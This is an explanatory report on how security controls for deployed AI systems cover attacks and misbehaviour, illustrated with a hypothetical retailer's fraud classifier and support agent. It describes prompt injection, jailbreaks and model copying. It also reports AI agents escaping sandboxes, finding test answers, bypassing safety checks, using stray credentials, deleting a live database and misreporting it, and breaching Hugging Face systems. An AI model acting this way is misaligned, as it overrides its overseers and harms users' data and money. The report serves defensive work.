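# Security controls for deployed AI systems and their coverage of attacks and of misbehaviour

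## The two families of risk and the places where controls act

Banks and shops now use machine learning systems to score payments for fraud, and language models answer customers, write software and move money. Such systems can do harm because somebody attacks or misuses them, or because they go wrong by themselves while everyone involved means well. Organisations guard against both kinds of harm with controls, which are technical or organisational measures that prevent a harm, detect it or limit its damage. Examples include access rules, input filters, sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what a program can reach), output checks and monitoring. Many controls work much better against one kind of harm than the other, so anyone choosing them has to know which kind each one addresses.

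### Following a request through the system

A hypothetical online retailer runs two such systems. Its fraud classifier is a predictive model, which outputs a score or a class. Its customer-support agent is a language model that can use tools to look up orders, read attachments, send emails and issue refunds. Training adjusted both models' internal numbers until their outputs fitted a large set of examples, and nobody wrote out rules for either one. Rescorla (2026) traces both kinds of harm to this origin in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*. Nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will behave on a new input, even one that closely resembles its training examples.

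When a customer pays for a coat, the retailer's website collects the order details (amount, delivery address, age of the account, country of the card) and passes them to the fraud classifier. The classifier only returns an estimated probability of fraud, say 0.91. A few lines of ordinary code compare this score with a threshold the retailer chose, perhaps 0.8, and hold the order for a member of staff because the score is higher. A log records the input, the score and the decision.

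The support agent works in a loop. A customer writes that a parcel arrived broken, attaches a document and asks for a refund. An ordinary program, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, sends the model the message and a list of the available tools with a description of each. The model outputs either a reply to the customer or structured text that names a tool. If it names a tool, the wrapper runs the tool and sends the result back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a reply to the customer. The model only produces text, and the wrapper calls the payment system to issue the refund. The wrapper can take several actions before a person checks any of them.

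The retailer can place a control at six points along these paths:

- It can decide who may use the system and how often.
- It can screen the input before the model processes it.
- It can change the model, through further training or standing instructions.
- It can limit what the system can reach, such as tools, files and passwords.
- It can check an output or a proposed action before it takes effect.
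- It can monitor the logs and respond to what turns up there.

The fraud classifier receives its input once, in fixed fields, but the agent receives new input on every turn of the loop, so a filter that screens only the customer's opening message never examines the attachment. Some points also offer a firmer barrier than others. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering account from the developer of the Claude models, distinguishes training and instructions, which shape what an agent tends to do, from limits on its environment, which determine what it can do.

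### Two families, divided by cause

Adversarial risk is harm that happens because a person deliberately attacks or misuses the system. Behavioural risk is harm from the system's own conduct, without anyone trying to cause it. The definitions separate the two by cause because the outcome is often the same.

An AI agent can expose data with or without an attacker's involvement. In one case that an outside party disclosed to Anthropic, a malicious file in a user's folder carried hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's account. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two cases with no attacker. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and another, trying to share a script for debugging, put together a command to post it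 on an outside code-sharing service. A filter that looks for planted instructions might have stopped the theft from the folder, but it would have found nothing in the other two cases. A limit on where the agent can send data might have stopped all three.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, give an older example of the same point. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message. Bob recomputes it, and a mismatch reveals that noise has corrupted the text. The checksum is useless against an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose, since she can compute a new checksum to match. Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect such changes. The keyed code also catches noise, so in this case the control built for attackers covers accidents too. This does not hold for all controls in machine learning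 systems, as the filter for planted instructions shows.

#### Attacks and misuse

Evasion means changing an input so that a model misclassifies it. To get a stolen card past the retailer's classifier, a fraudster might bring the score below 0.8 by splitting one large order into several small ones or using an account that has been inactive for a year.

Model copying, also called model extraction or model stealing, means sending a model many queries and using the answers to build a working imitation. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites researchers who recovered a credit-risk model from a commercial service with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. The copy may be valuable in itself, and it also lets the fraudster practise evasion without leaving a record in the retailer's logs.

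Prompt injection means redirecting a language model by planting instructions in material it reads. The document attached to the refund request might contain a line of white text on a white background that tells the agent to email another customer's order history. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, that this works because data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. They compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

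Misuse requires only a user who turns the system to a harmful end, for example by coaxing the support agent into drafting scam emails in the retailer's name. When the owner has restricted what the system may do, users try to persuade the model to ignore the restrictions, which is known as jailbreaking.

Most of these attacks require no break-in. Siva Kumar and colleagues list eleven kinds of intentional failure, and in seven of them, including evasion and model copying, the attacker does not violate access rules in the traditional sense. The attacker sends queries as any customer would, so passwords and permissions alone cannot protect against attacks either.

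#### Misbehaviour without an attacker

Distribution shift is a change that makes live data differ from the model's training data. If the retailer starts selling in a new country, addresses and spending habits absent from the training data may push legitimate orders over the threshold. Even small changes can cause failures. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which software agents learned to cross a simulated grid without stepping into lava, but failed to avoid the lava when the researchers moved it slightly.

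Invented facts, often called hallucinations, are false statements that a language model produces in the same confident tone as true ones. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which draws on evidence from before December 2025, lists a documented case in which an AI system cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. A similar case could easily have occurred at the retailer.

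Anthropic uses "honest mistake" to mean an action that rests on a wrong assumption about what it will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a private test copy. The support agent makes one if it refunds the wrong order because two customers share a surname. In an overeager action, the agent has the goal right but takes a step towards it that the user did not authorise. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project), and it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server. Another agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. At the retailer, a customer might ask where a parcel is, and the agent might cancel the order and place a new one.

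The last risk is that a system pursues an unintended goal. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, developers may specify a goal that only approximates what they want. For example, an agent rewarded for high customer ratings could learn to refund everyone who complains. Second, the training examples may also fit a goal the developers didn't intend. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

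### How published classifications divide the ground

Siva Kumar and colleagues made this distinction in 2019, calling the two kinds of failure "intentional" and "unintentional". They listed both in one document so that engineers, lawyers and policymakers could share a vocabulary. Later classifications mostly cover one kind or use categories that span both.

Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks, not failures that occur without an adversary, such as inaccuracy. They sort attacks by the type of system and by the attacker's objective, which may be to make the system unavailable, to make it perform wrongly, to extract private information or, for generative models, to enable misuse. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025), in *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, object that sorting by objective makes the same attack appear several times. For example, model poisoning,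 in which an attacker tampers with the model itself, has three identifiers. The objection is fair for anyone drawing up a checklist, although the retailer can use the attacker's objective to identify which asset is in danger.

Anthropic divides the risks of agents into user misuse, model misbehaviour and external attackers. In its account of Claude Code, a coding agent, it lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager behaviour, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic had not seen this last cause in practice when it wrote the account. Bengio and colleagues consider society as a whole and divide the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks, such as effects on employment, arise from the spread of AI across an economy, so controls on a single deployment can do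 little about them.

The same event can therefore land in quite different places:

| Event | Vassilev and colleagues | Anthropic, three types | Anthropic, four causes | Bengio and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster evades the classifier | Integrity violation | Outside (agents only) | Outside (agents only) | Outside (general-purpose AI only) |
| Planted text redirects the agent | Availability, integrity or privacy attack | External attackers | Prompt injection | Treated beside malfunctions and under cyberattacks |
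| User jailbreaks the agent to write scam emails | Misuse enablement | User misuse | Not listed | Malicious use |
| Agent cancels an order unasked | Outside | Model misbehaviour | Overeager behaviour | Malfunction |
| Agent invents a refund policy | Outside | Not listed unless it leads to an action | Not listed unless it leads to an action | Malfunction |

A retailer that used only the NIST taxonomy would list nothing for the bottom two rows, and one that used only Anthropic's pages would overlook its own fraud classifier.

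In everyday use, the adversarial family is called "security" and the behavioural one "safety". Rescorla calls this usage "conventional (but not universal)", and Lin and colleagues argue for making it standard, but usage still varies. Lin and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* counted malicious use as a safety matter. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat security as part of safety, while Vassilev and colleagues say that resistance to attacks is neither part of safety nor a complete answer to it. Government usage has shifted too, with the UK's AI Safety Institute becoming the AI Security Institute in February 2025. A product sold as "AI safety" may therefore filter jailbreaks, catch overeager actions or do something else, so the buyer has to ask which causes of harm it acts on.

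### Borderline cases

Asking whether the harm would still have happened if nobody had wanted it settles most disputes about cause. This test works less well in three cases.

Suppose an employee of the retailer tells the support agent to refund every order on a list, and attaches the wrong list. Anthropic classifies this as user misuse, a category that covers users who cause harm "either maliciously or through carelessness". It fits better in the behavioural family than the adversarial one, even though the agent did as it was told, because nobody intended harm. Controls that look for hostile intent would therefore not help, but a confirmation step or a cap on the total refunded would, as they do against an agent's own mistakes. Intent can also be hard to read from the outside. Rescorla notes that models sometimes refuse innocent requests, which gives users a reason to try again with a more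 insistent prompt, such as a claim that they will lose their job. In a log, these users may look much like people attempting a jailbreak.

An injected agent is the reverse case. The agent performs the harmful act, but the risk is adversarial because the act would not have happened without an attacker. This is true even though the attacker exploits a behavioural weakness, the model's readiness to follow instructions wherever they appear. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt that looked like routine work, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The person who wrote the email caused the leak, although the employee was careless and the agent complied. Defences that compare an action with the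 user's wishes did not help, because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, either by blocking the outgoing transfer or by keeping the credentials out of reach.

The hardest case is a capable model that looks for ways around a restriction. Anthropic reports that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and worked out which benchmark they were running on to decrypt its answer key. When a safety check stopped a software release, another agent retried with an option that skips the check. Nobody wanted these actions, so the cause is behavioural, but they resemble an intrusion because the model probes for a route that no one thought to close. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled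 simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. The experimenters set out to elicit that behaviour, so the tests are weak evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

The case changes the standard for controls, which have to withstand the kind of testing a fraudster would do even when no one is attacking the agent. A retailer's written instruction that "refunds above £200 need approval" is not enough if the agent can split a £300 refund into two of £150 to solve the customer's problem. Anthropic expects this to matter more as models improve, because more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal.

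### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Controls that sort cases into harmful and harmless make two kinds of errors. The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that a control lets through. The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags.

Suppose the support agent proposes 1,000 refunds in a week, and staff later judge 20 of them harmful and 980 harmless. An automatic check blocks 15 of the harmful refunds and lets 5 through, so its miss rate is 5 out of 20, or 25%. It also blocks 49 of the harmless ones, so its false-alarm rate is 49 out of 980, or 5%. Of the 64 refunds it blocked, 49 were for customers who were entitled to the money. When harmful cases are rare, most alarms can be false even if the false-alarm rate is small.

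The single miss rate also does not show how the check performs on each family of risk. Suppose 12 of the 20 harmful refunds came from attacks and 8 from the agent's own errors, and the check blocked 11 of the attacks but only 4 of the errors. Its miss rate is then about 8% for adversarial risk and 50% for behavioural risk. A supplier could truthfully quote only the 8%, or only the overall 25%.

Lowering either the miss rate or the false-alarm rate usually raises the other. A check that blocks every refund misses nothing but has a false-alarm rate of 100%. Rates measured on few cases are also imprecise, a particular problem for misbehaviour because harmful examples from real use are scarce. Anthropic tested its action classifier (a separate model that allows or blocks each step an agent proposes) on 52 real overeager actions. The classifier let through about nine, a miss rate of 17%, and one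 more or one fewer would have changed that rate by about two percentage points. Attack examples are easier to produce in bulk, but a rate measured on a fixed set of them doesn't account for real attackers rewording a failed attempt and trying again.

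## Listing the risks of a deployment and choosing from published catalogues

The retailer lists its own risks first and then looks for controls to address them. A team that opens a catalogue of controls before writing down what could go wrong usually ends up guarding against whatever risks the catalogue was written for.

### The retailer's eight risks

The retailer trained its fraud classifier on three years of its own orders, nearly all of them for clothing. The support agent runs on a language model that a supplier hosts, and its standing instructions include the refund policy.

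The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* suggests finding out what is at stake in such a system by asking what the model can "read, disclose, modify, or trigger, and with whose privileges". The Exchange is a free reference of more than 300 pages by over 170 experts. It is a project of OWASP, a non-profit best known for its lists of web security flaws. The classifier only reads an order and returns a number. The agent can read any customer's orders, write to anyone and move money, so it accounts for five of the eight risks.

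| Risk | Asset | Cause | Harm | Can the retailer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments shaped to pass the classifier | Stock and income | A fraudster | Goods leave, and the cardholder's bank takes the money back | Only until the parcel ships |
| Instructions hidden in an email | Customer data, refund money | An outside attacker | The agent sends a stranger's order history to the attacker | No |
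| Copying the classifier through queries | The classifier | A fraudster | The fraudster rehearses evasion out of sight | No |
| A customer coaxes out an undue refund | Refund money | The customer | The retailer loses the money | Rarely |
| Shift after a new product line | Sales, stock | New orders that look unlike the training data | The website holds honest orders or passes bad ones | Held orders yes, shipped goods no |
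| An invented refund policy | Customers' trust, money | The agent | A customer relies on a rule that does not exist | Partly, though the retailer may have to honour it |
| A refund to the wrong customer | Refund money | The agent | One customer gets a windfall and another waits | Often, if staff notice soon |
| Use of a credential the agent came across | Whatever the credential opens | The agent | Changes to records outside its task | Depends on backups |

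The first four risks are adversarial and the last four behavioural. The shift might come when the retailer starts to sell phones, which cost more than coats and which people often send to a new address. The credential might be an administrator password that an employee once pasted into an order note. The agent reads the notes, and if an ordinary lookup fails, it may try the password to help the customer.

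The table needs a column for the cause because the coaxed refund and the misdirected refund put the same money at risk and look alike in the accounts, yet a check for customers who lie will not catch the misdirected refund. In that case the customer told the truth but shares a surname with someone else.

Discovering a harmful action late is more useful if the action can be reversed. If a nightly report shows a misdirected refund, staff have a fair chance of getting the money back, but they can't retrieve an order history that was emailed that afternoon. The OWASP AI Exchange's *General controls* recommends showing anyone who must approve an agent's action its estimated impact and whether it is reversible. The retailer can fill in that information now, before a customer is waiting for a refund.

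### Prevents, detects, limits or does nothing

With the list in place, the team takes one control at a time, goes down the eight rows and writes one of four answers in each:

- The control *prevents* the harm if it stops the harmful step before it takes effect.
- It *detects* the harm if it brings the harm to somebody's notice afterwards.
- It *limits* the harm if the harm still happens but stays smaller.
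- Otherwise it does *nothing*.

Suppose the payment system caps total refunds on any order at £200 unless a member of staff approves more. The cap limits the coaxed refund and the misdirected one. It also limits how much money an attacker can steal with a hidden instruction, but it does not protect the order history, so that row needs a separate answer for each harm. The cap does nothing about the invented policy or the three classifier risks, and nothing about the password if the password opens the order database.

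Some controls are harder to label. The OWASP AI Exchange classes restricting an agent's permissions as prevention and overseeing its behaviour as detection, but it adds that oversight can be "reactive or gate-based". Oversight prevents a loss if it holds a bad refund, but only detects the loss if the refund shows up in a report the next morning. The team should therefore label the control by how it will run at the retailer, whatever its supplier calls it. The label doesn't show how often the control fails, which has to be measured.

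The choice of control also depends on who can apply it. *Risks*, part of Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), divides the work between "model creators", who train or develop models, and "model consumers", who build products on them. The retailer is the creator of its classifier, so it can retrain it on examples of evasion. It is only a consumer of the agent's model, so it depends on the supplier for any change to that model. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, the customer of a hosted model is still responsible for prompts, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring.

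### Catalogues that start from attacks

NIST has long maintained SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security and privacy controls for computer systems, and is now writing overlays of it for AI. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one technology, for instance by adding guidance or filling in values such as how often to scan for weaknesses. On 20 October 2026 NIST renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order of 29 September required federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST did not change its earlier documents, so the retailer will find the project under both names.

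The overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Roughly, this means that only the right people can read it, nobody changes it improperly, and it is there when people need it. An agent can breach all three by accident, so these aims alone would not exclude behavioural risk. The overlays are narrower than their aims because of the way NIST picks the controls.

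NIST (2026) set out the method in an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. NIST starts from its own taxonomy of attacks (Vassilev et al.), matches each attack to controls in SP 800-53, identifies the controls that an organisation with moderate security needs should already have, and tailors the result. The outline has eleven worked entries, each ending with the identifier of at least one attack.

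This works well for two of the retailer's rows. One entry covers boundary protections that stop outsiders from extracting the model or its training data through ordinary use, which is the copying risk. Another calls for automated monitoring that detects evasion attempts and unusual query patterns. But the outline mentions drift, the gradual kind of distribution shift, only once, in an entry on analysing the impact of changes. NIST warns there that a minor configuration change could introduce bias or drift, though even this entry carries an attack identifier. The retailer did not change any configuration when it began selling phones, so the entry would not prompt anyone to check the classifier.

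The outline is unfinished. NIST asked reviewers to point out gaps, including controls missing from SP 800-53, and it listed continuous monitoring and fail-safe procedures among the controls it had yet to write up. Either could help against shift. One worked entry already includes a failure with no attacker, in which a model overloads its own system through uncontrolled updates. The mapping also understates what some controls do. NIST selected least privilege, which gives each person, service or agent only the access its task needs, because of attacks on the model, but the same restriction could keep an agent out of a database it doesn't need. The retailer can use such an entry for a purpose that NIST didn't list.

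The overlays offer little for the support agent so far. NIST plans to release the volume on agents last of the five and expects to finalise the series in 2027, resources permitting.

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) also starts from attacks. It defines AI safety broadly, including helping systems to behave ethically and reliably, but its taxonomy is narrower. One part sorts technical threats under 19 objectives an attacker might have, and the other lists 25 categories of harmful content and safety. An agent that refunds the wrong person by mistake fits neither part, because there is no attacker and the agent has produced no toxic text.

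A table in the same report grades existing catalogues on seven dimensions, such as supply chain and content safety, and only Cisco's framework gets full marks. None of the seven dimensions covers failures that occur without an attacker. Buyers can expect this of any comparison that a supplier draws up, since the choice of dimensions strongly affects which framework scores best.

### Entries that cover accidents

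About nine months later, in *Evolving With Agentic Risk*, Cisco announced a second version that filled part of the gap. It adds an objective called Agentic Autonomy Failures, for cases where an agent goes off course and nobody can identify an outside instruction that caused it. The objective's three branches are excessive agency (acting beyond the authority the agent received), goal drift (replacing the goal or adding unauthorised work to it) and reward hacking (making the result look successful, for example by gaming a metric). If a user, an attacker or a poisoned document supplied the new direction, Cisco files the case under Goal Hijacking instead, arguing that the two call for different controls.

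Cisco illustrates the objective with real events. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite users' repeated instructions to change nothing, and then wrongly said the deletion was irreversible. Cisco classifies this as excessive agency. A year later OpenAI reported that agents running with reduced safeguards had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, got around network controls and compromised part of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Many of the agents recognised that this was out of bounds but kept looking for ways to influence the program that scored them. Cisco classifies that incident as reward hacking combined with excessive agency. According to Cisco, a content filter would probably not react to failures like these.

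At the retailer, the password in the order note is a clear case of excessive agency. The misdirected refund doesn't fit any of the three branches. The agent had authority to issue refunds, kept to its goal and did not game anything, but it was wrong about which customer it was dealing with.

Google's catalogue covers this case better. One of its fifteen risks, Rogue Actions, covers unintended actions by an agent "whether accidental or malicious". Google traces the accidental ones to mistakes in planning, reasoning or sensing the environment, and the malicious ones to attacks such as prompt injection. Google's *Controls* maps four controls to this risk: checking outputs, restricting the agent's permissions, asking users to approve actions, and logging what the agent does. This gives the retailer a starting point for both the misdirected refund and the password. A team should read both SAIF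 pages, because logging is a new control that the risk page doesn't yet list under Rogue Actions.

The rest of Google's list is mostly attacks, with a few entries on data handling. No entry specifically covers an invented refund policy. Google mentions false statements while discussing what models infer about people, but sets them aside as "a factuality issue". The nearest entry is Insecure Model Output, which also covers accidents, but Google's examples there are a link to malware and a phishing email. Distribution shift has no entry either, though Google notes under evasion that ordinary wear on a stop sign can make a model misread it if the model wasn't trained on worn signs, just as an attacker's stickers can. The control Google lists for that entry is adversarial training and testing, which won't show the retailer that phone buyers differ from coat buyers.

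The OWASP AI Exchange instead has a separate group of controls for limiting the effects of unwanted behaviour, whatever the cause. The causes it lists include attacks, poor training data, stale models, engineering mistakes, and feedback loops in which a model's output ends up in later training data. Because the controls are grouped by effect, the retailer can use them without first deciding whether anyone meant harm. The seven controls are oversight, least model privilege, model alignment, transparency, continuous validation, explainability and testing for unwanted bias. Continuous validation means testing the model repeatedly during use and, according to the Exchange, includes checking whether live inputs have moved away from the training data. Of all the controls in these catalogues, continuous validation addresses the phone problem most directly.

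The Exchange also notes that strict checks on the form of a tool call will pass a call that is valid but wrong in context. Such checks would not stop £60 from going to the wrong Ms Patel, because they do not catch what the Exchange calls "correct parameters with unintended business outcomes".

| Behavioural risk | NIST, predictive outline | Google | OWASP AI Exchange, unwanted behaviour | Cisco, autonomy failures |
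|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift after a new product line | Drift, after configuration changes | No entry | Continuous validation | No entry |
| Invented refund policy | Outside (predictive models only) | Insecure Model Output, loosely | Oversight | No entry |
| Refund to the wrong customer | Outside | Rogue Actions | Oversight | No clear entry |
| Use of a found credential | Outside | Rogue Actions | Least model privilege | Excessive agency |

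### Errors and attacks in Article 15

European law separates attacks from misbehaviour more clearly than most catalogues do. Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for recruitment and credit scoring. In the official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that arise from interacting with people or other systems. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans, and it requires developers of systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, and it names poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality. A company that documented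 only its defences against those attacks would have met paragraph 5 but not addressed paragraph 4.

Neither paragraph applies yet. A European Union amending law of 8 July 2026 postponed their start to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore have little detailed guidance on what would satisfy Article 15.

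Article 15 probably does not apply to the retailer in any case. Annex III, as published by the Future of Life Institute, includes systems that judge people's creditworthiness but excepts those that detect financial fraud. A legal commentary on Mondaq explains that the exception applies only if fraud detection is the system's main purpose. If the retailer began to use the fraud score to decide who may pay in instalments, it could lose the exception. Most of the duties would then fall on the system's provider, as Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. A retailer that built its own classifier would probably count as the provider. A support agent that refunds coats does not appear to fall under Annex III. The retailer can still use Article 15 as a simple check of its own paperwork, which should contain something relevant to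 each of the article's two paragraphs.

### How the behavioural half stays empty

The usual mistake is to choose controls from a catalogue without first listing the deployment's own risks, and it is easy to make with any of these catalogues, including the broader ones. Suppose the retailer's security team skips its own list, opens Google's page of controls and looks up the threats it knows, finding prompt injection, evasion and model copying. It adopts the controls mapped to them, which are input filters, output checks, adversarial testing and access management. It also adds red teaming (staged attacks on one's own system) and threat detection, which Google maps to "All" risks. The work seems complete because every threat the team looked up now has a control.

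Checking the controls against the eight rows shows gaps. The input filter doesn't stop a refund to the wrong customer, because the email was harmless. Access management doesn't stop it either, because everyone involved was entitled to write in. The two controls marked "All", red teaming and threat detection, are the most misleading. Google defines red teaming as adversarial attacks on one's own products and threat detection as alerts on internal or external attacks. A misdirected refund involves no attack, so a team that records "All" as "detects" in all eight rows will be wrong in about half of them.

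Google maps the output check to Rogue Actions as well as to prompt injection. The check could catch the misdirected refund if somebody set it up to compare each refund with the order and the sender of the email. A team that bought it to stop prompt injection will more likely have set it up to look for leaked data and suspicious links. It would then cover only one of the two families, and the product's name doesn't show which.

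Professional habit explains much of this. Security teams learn to start from an attacker, and the catalogues they use encourage it. Even the OWASP AI Exchange, which has a group on unwanted behaviour, directs newcomers to select the threats that apply to them and then follow each threat to its controls. A reader who does this may never think to look in that group for a failure that has no attacker. The Exchange also calls the control of such behaviour a shared responsibility that goes beyond security. In practice, the security team may leave distribution shift to the data scientists, while the data scientists assume that somebody else is watching the live system.

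The retailer can avoid most of this by settling its eight rows before anyone opens a catalogue, giving each row a named owner and writing "nothing" where that is the true answer. For the behavioural rows, the retailer should go straight to the OWASP group, Google's Rogue Actions and Cisco's autonomy failures. Where these offer only a general heading, as they do for the misdirected refund, the retailer has to write the control itself. A rule that a refund can only go back to the card that paid for the order would cost little and would remove most of the ways the agent could pay the wrong person.

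## Deciding who may use the model and how often

The first chance to stop an attacker comes before the model receives a request. Authentication establishes who is sending the request, usually through a password, a second factor or a key that a program presents. Authorisation determines what that person or program may do. A rate limit caps how many requests they can send in a given time.

### What each control costs an attacker

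If the model is behind a login page, an attacker needs a new account or somebody else's. Either one takes money or effort to get and ties the attacker's requests to an identity that the retailer can suspend. OWASP's *Input threats*, a page of the AI Exchange, recommends making new accounts harder to open, for instance with multi-factor authentication, CAPTCHAs or identity checks.

Authorisation by role reduces the number of accounts worth stealing. At the retailer, customers can place orders and chat with the support agent. Only the payment service and two data scientists can call the fraud classifier, and the data scientists may send it test orders in bulk and see the exact scores. A customer learns only whether an order shipped. A fraudster who wants the exact score has to bribe or phish one of the data scientists or break into the payment service. OWASP counts insiders and compromised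 accounts as the main risks that remain once access control is in place.

OWASP sees the main purpose of a rate limit as slowing the trial and error behind many attacks. RAND, a research organisation, takes the more traditional view in a table that matches controls to threats. The table lists rate limits as a control for resource exhaustion and abuse of business processes, but puts model stealing under access control. A retailer that followed RAND would probably set its limit just below the point where its servers slow down. That could be hundreds of queries a minute, which would barely slow anyone copying the classifier.

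### How much time a rate limit buys

OWASP gives the example of an attack that needs 10,000 queries when the limit is one query a minute. The attack takes about seven days. In general, if each account may send r queries a minute and the attacker has k accounts, an attack that needs N queries takes N / (r × k) minutes.

An attacker with 50 accounts has to send only 200 queries from each and finishes in 3 hours and 20 minutes. To make the attack take seven days again, the retailer would have to limit each account to one query every 50 minutes. That limit might work for orders, since few honest shoppers place two within an hour, but nobody could hold a conversation with the support agent at that pace.

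A limit on total use across all accounts partly addresses this weakness. Suppose honest customers send the agent up to 30 messages a minute at the busiest time of day, so the retailer caps the total at 40. Fifty accounts could otherwise send 50 messages a minute, so on a quiet night the cap only lengthens their attack from 200 minutes to 250. It slows an attack from 5,000 accounts far more, from two minutes to 250. However, an attacker who fills the quota also locks out honest customers.

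A rate limit on the fraud classifier may keep it from working as intended, because every payment has to go through it. OWASP lists real-time fraud detection among the systems where this can happen. The retailer can instead limit payment attempts per account, card or device, and leave the classifier uncapped.

Few attacks need as many as 10,000 queries. The times below use one figure from each of OWASP's ranges and assume a limit of one query a minute per account.

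| Attack | OWASP's estimate of queries | Figure assumed | One account | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion without knowledge of the model | Thousands | 3,000 | 50 hours | 1 hour |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | About a tenth as many | 300 | 5 hours | 6 minutes |
| Prompt injection, or extracting training data | Dozens to hundreds, or a few ready-made inputs | 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 minutes |
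| Adversarial patch (a small local change, such as a sticker on a road sign) | Tens | 30 | 30 minutes | Under a minute |
| Attack prepared on a similar model | None | 0 | No delay | No delay |

OWASP says only that the number of queries needed to copy a model grows with the variety of possible inputs. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention a commercial credit-risk model that took 1,150 queries to copy. If each account were limited to one query a minute, that would take about 19 hours with one account and 23 minutes with 50. Even the 19-hour delay helps little unless someone is watching for the pattern of queries and can act on it within the day.

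The last row of the table applies differently to the retailer's two systems. Nobody sells the retailer's fraud classifier, so a fraudster who wants to practise on a similar model has to build one first, and the rate limit slows that step. But the support agent runs on a hosted model that other companies can rent. An attacker can rent the same model, refine a hidden instruction until it works, and then send the retailer a single email, so the retailer's rate limit doesn't slow the attack.

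### Identity for agents

The support agent also has to prove its identity to the order database and the payment system, because it sends them requests without a person at the keyboard. The simplest method is a fixed API key, which works like a long password for programs. Anyone who copies the key can use it until somebody changes it. OWASP recommends short-lived tokens instead. Other software should issue and replace these automatically, so that the agent does not manage its own credentials.

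Suppose Ms Patel logs in and asks for a refund on a torn coat. The retailer's identity service issues a token that expires after ten minutes. The token lists the support agent, the conversation, Ms Patel's customer number and the permitted operations, such as reading orders and issuing refunds. The payment system checks the signature, the expiry time and the operation on every call. When the conversation ends, the identity service cancels the token and issues a new one for the next customer's conversation.

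The customer number matters most when one agent passes work to another. If the support agent asks a second agent to book a courier, OWASP wants that request to carry a verifiable reference to the first agent and to the person it acts for. Otherwise the courier company's log shows only the second agent, and nobody can trace a mistaken booking back to Ms Patel's conversation. Trust should not pass along the chain. If the payment system trusts the support agent, and the support agent trusts the courier agent, that is no reason for the payment system to accept requests from the courier agent.

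As OWASP puts it, "Authentication confirms identity, not intent". Suppose the document Ms Patel attaches carries a hidden instruction to fetch a stranger's order history, and the token lets the agent read any customer's orders. The database returns the data because the signature is genuine, the token is four minutes old, the agent is the right one and the operation is permitted. A token that covered only Ms Patel's own orders would have stopped the request, but only because its permission was narrower, and it would have done so whatever the agent's intent. The record could also mislead investigators, since it names Ms Patel, who may have received the document from somebody else.

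If credentials are stolen, checking them no longer confirms who is using them. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents relied partly on stolen credentials, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company then revoked and replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. Short lifetimes limit how long a stolen credential works even if nobody revokes it, although an agent can do a great deal in ten minutes.

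### Restricted release as access control

Suppliers apply the same controls to whole models. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company still had to develop safeguards to block its most dangerous outputs. Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it.

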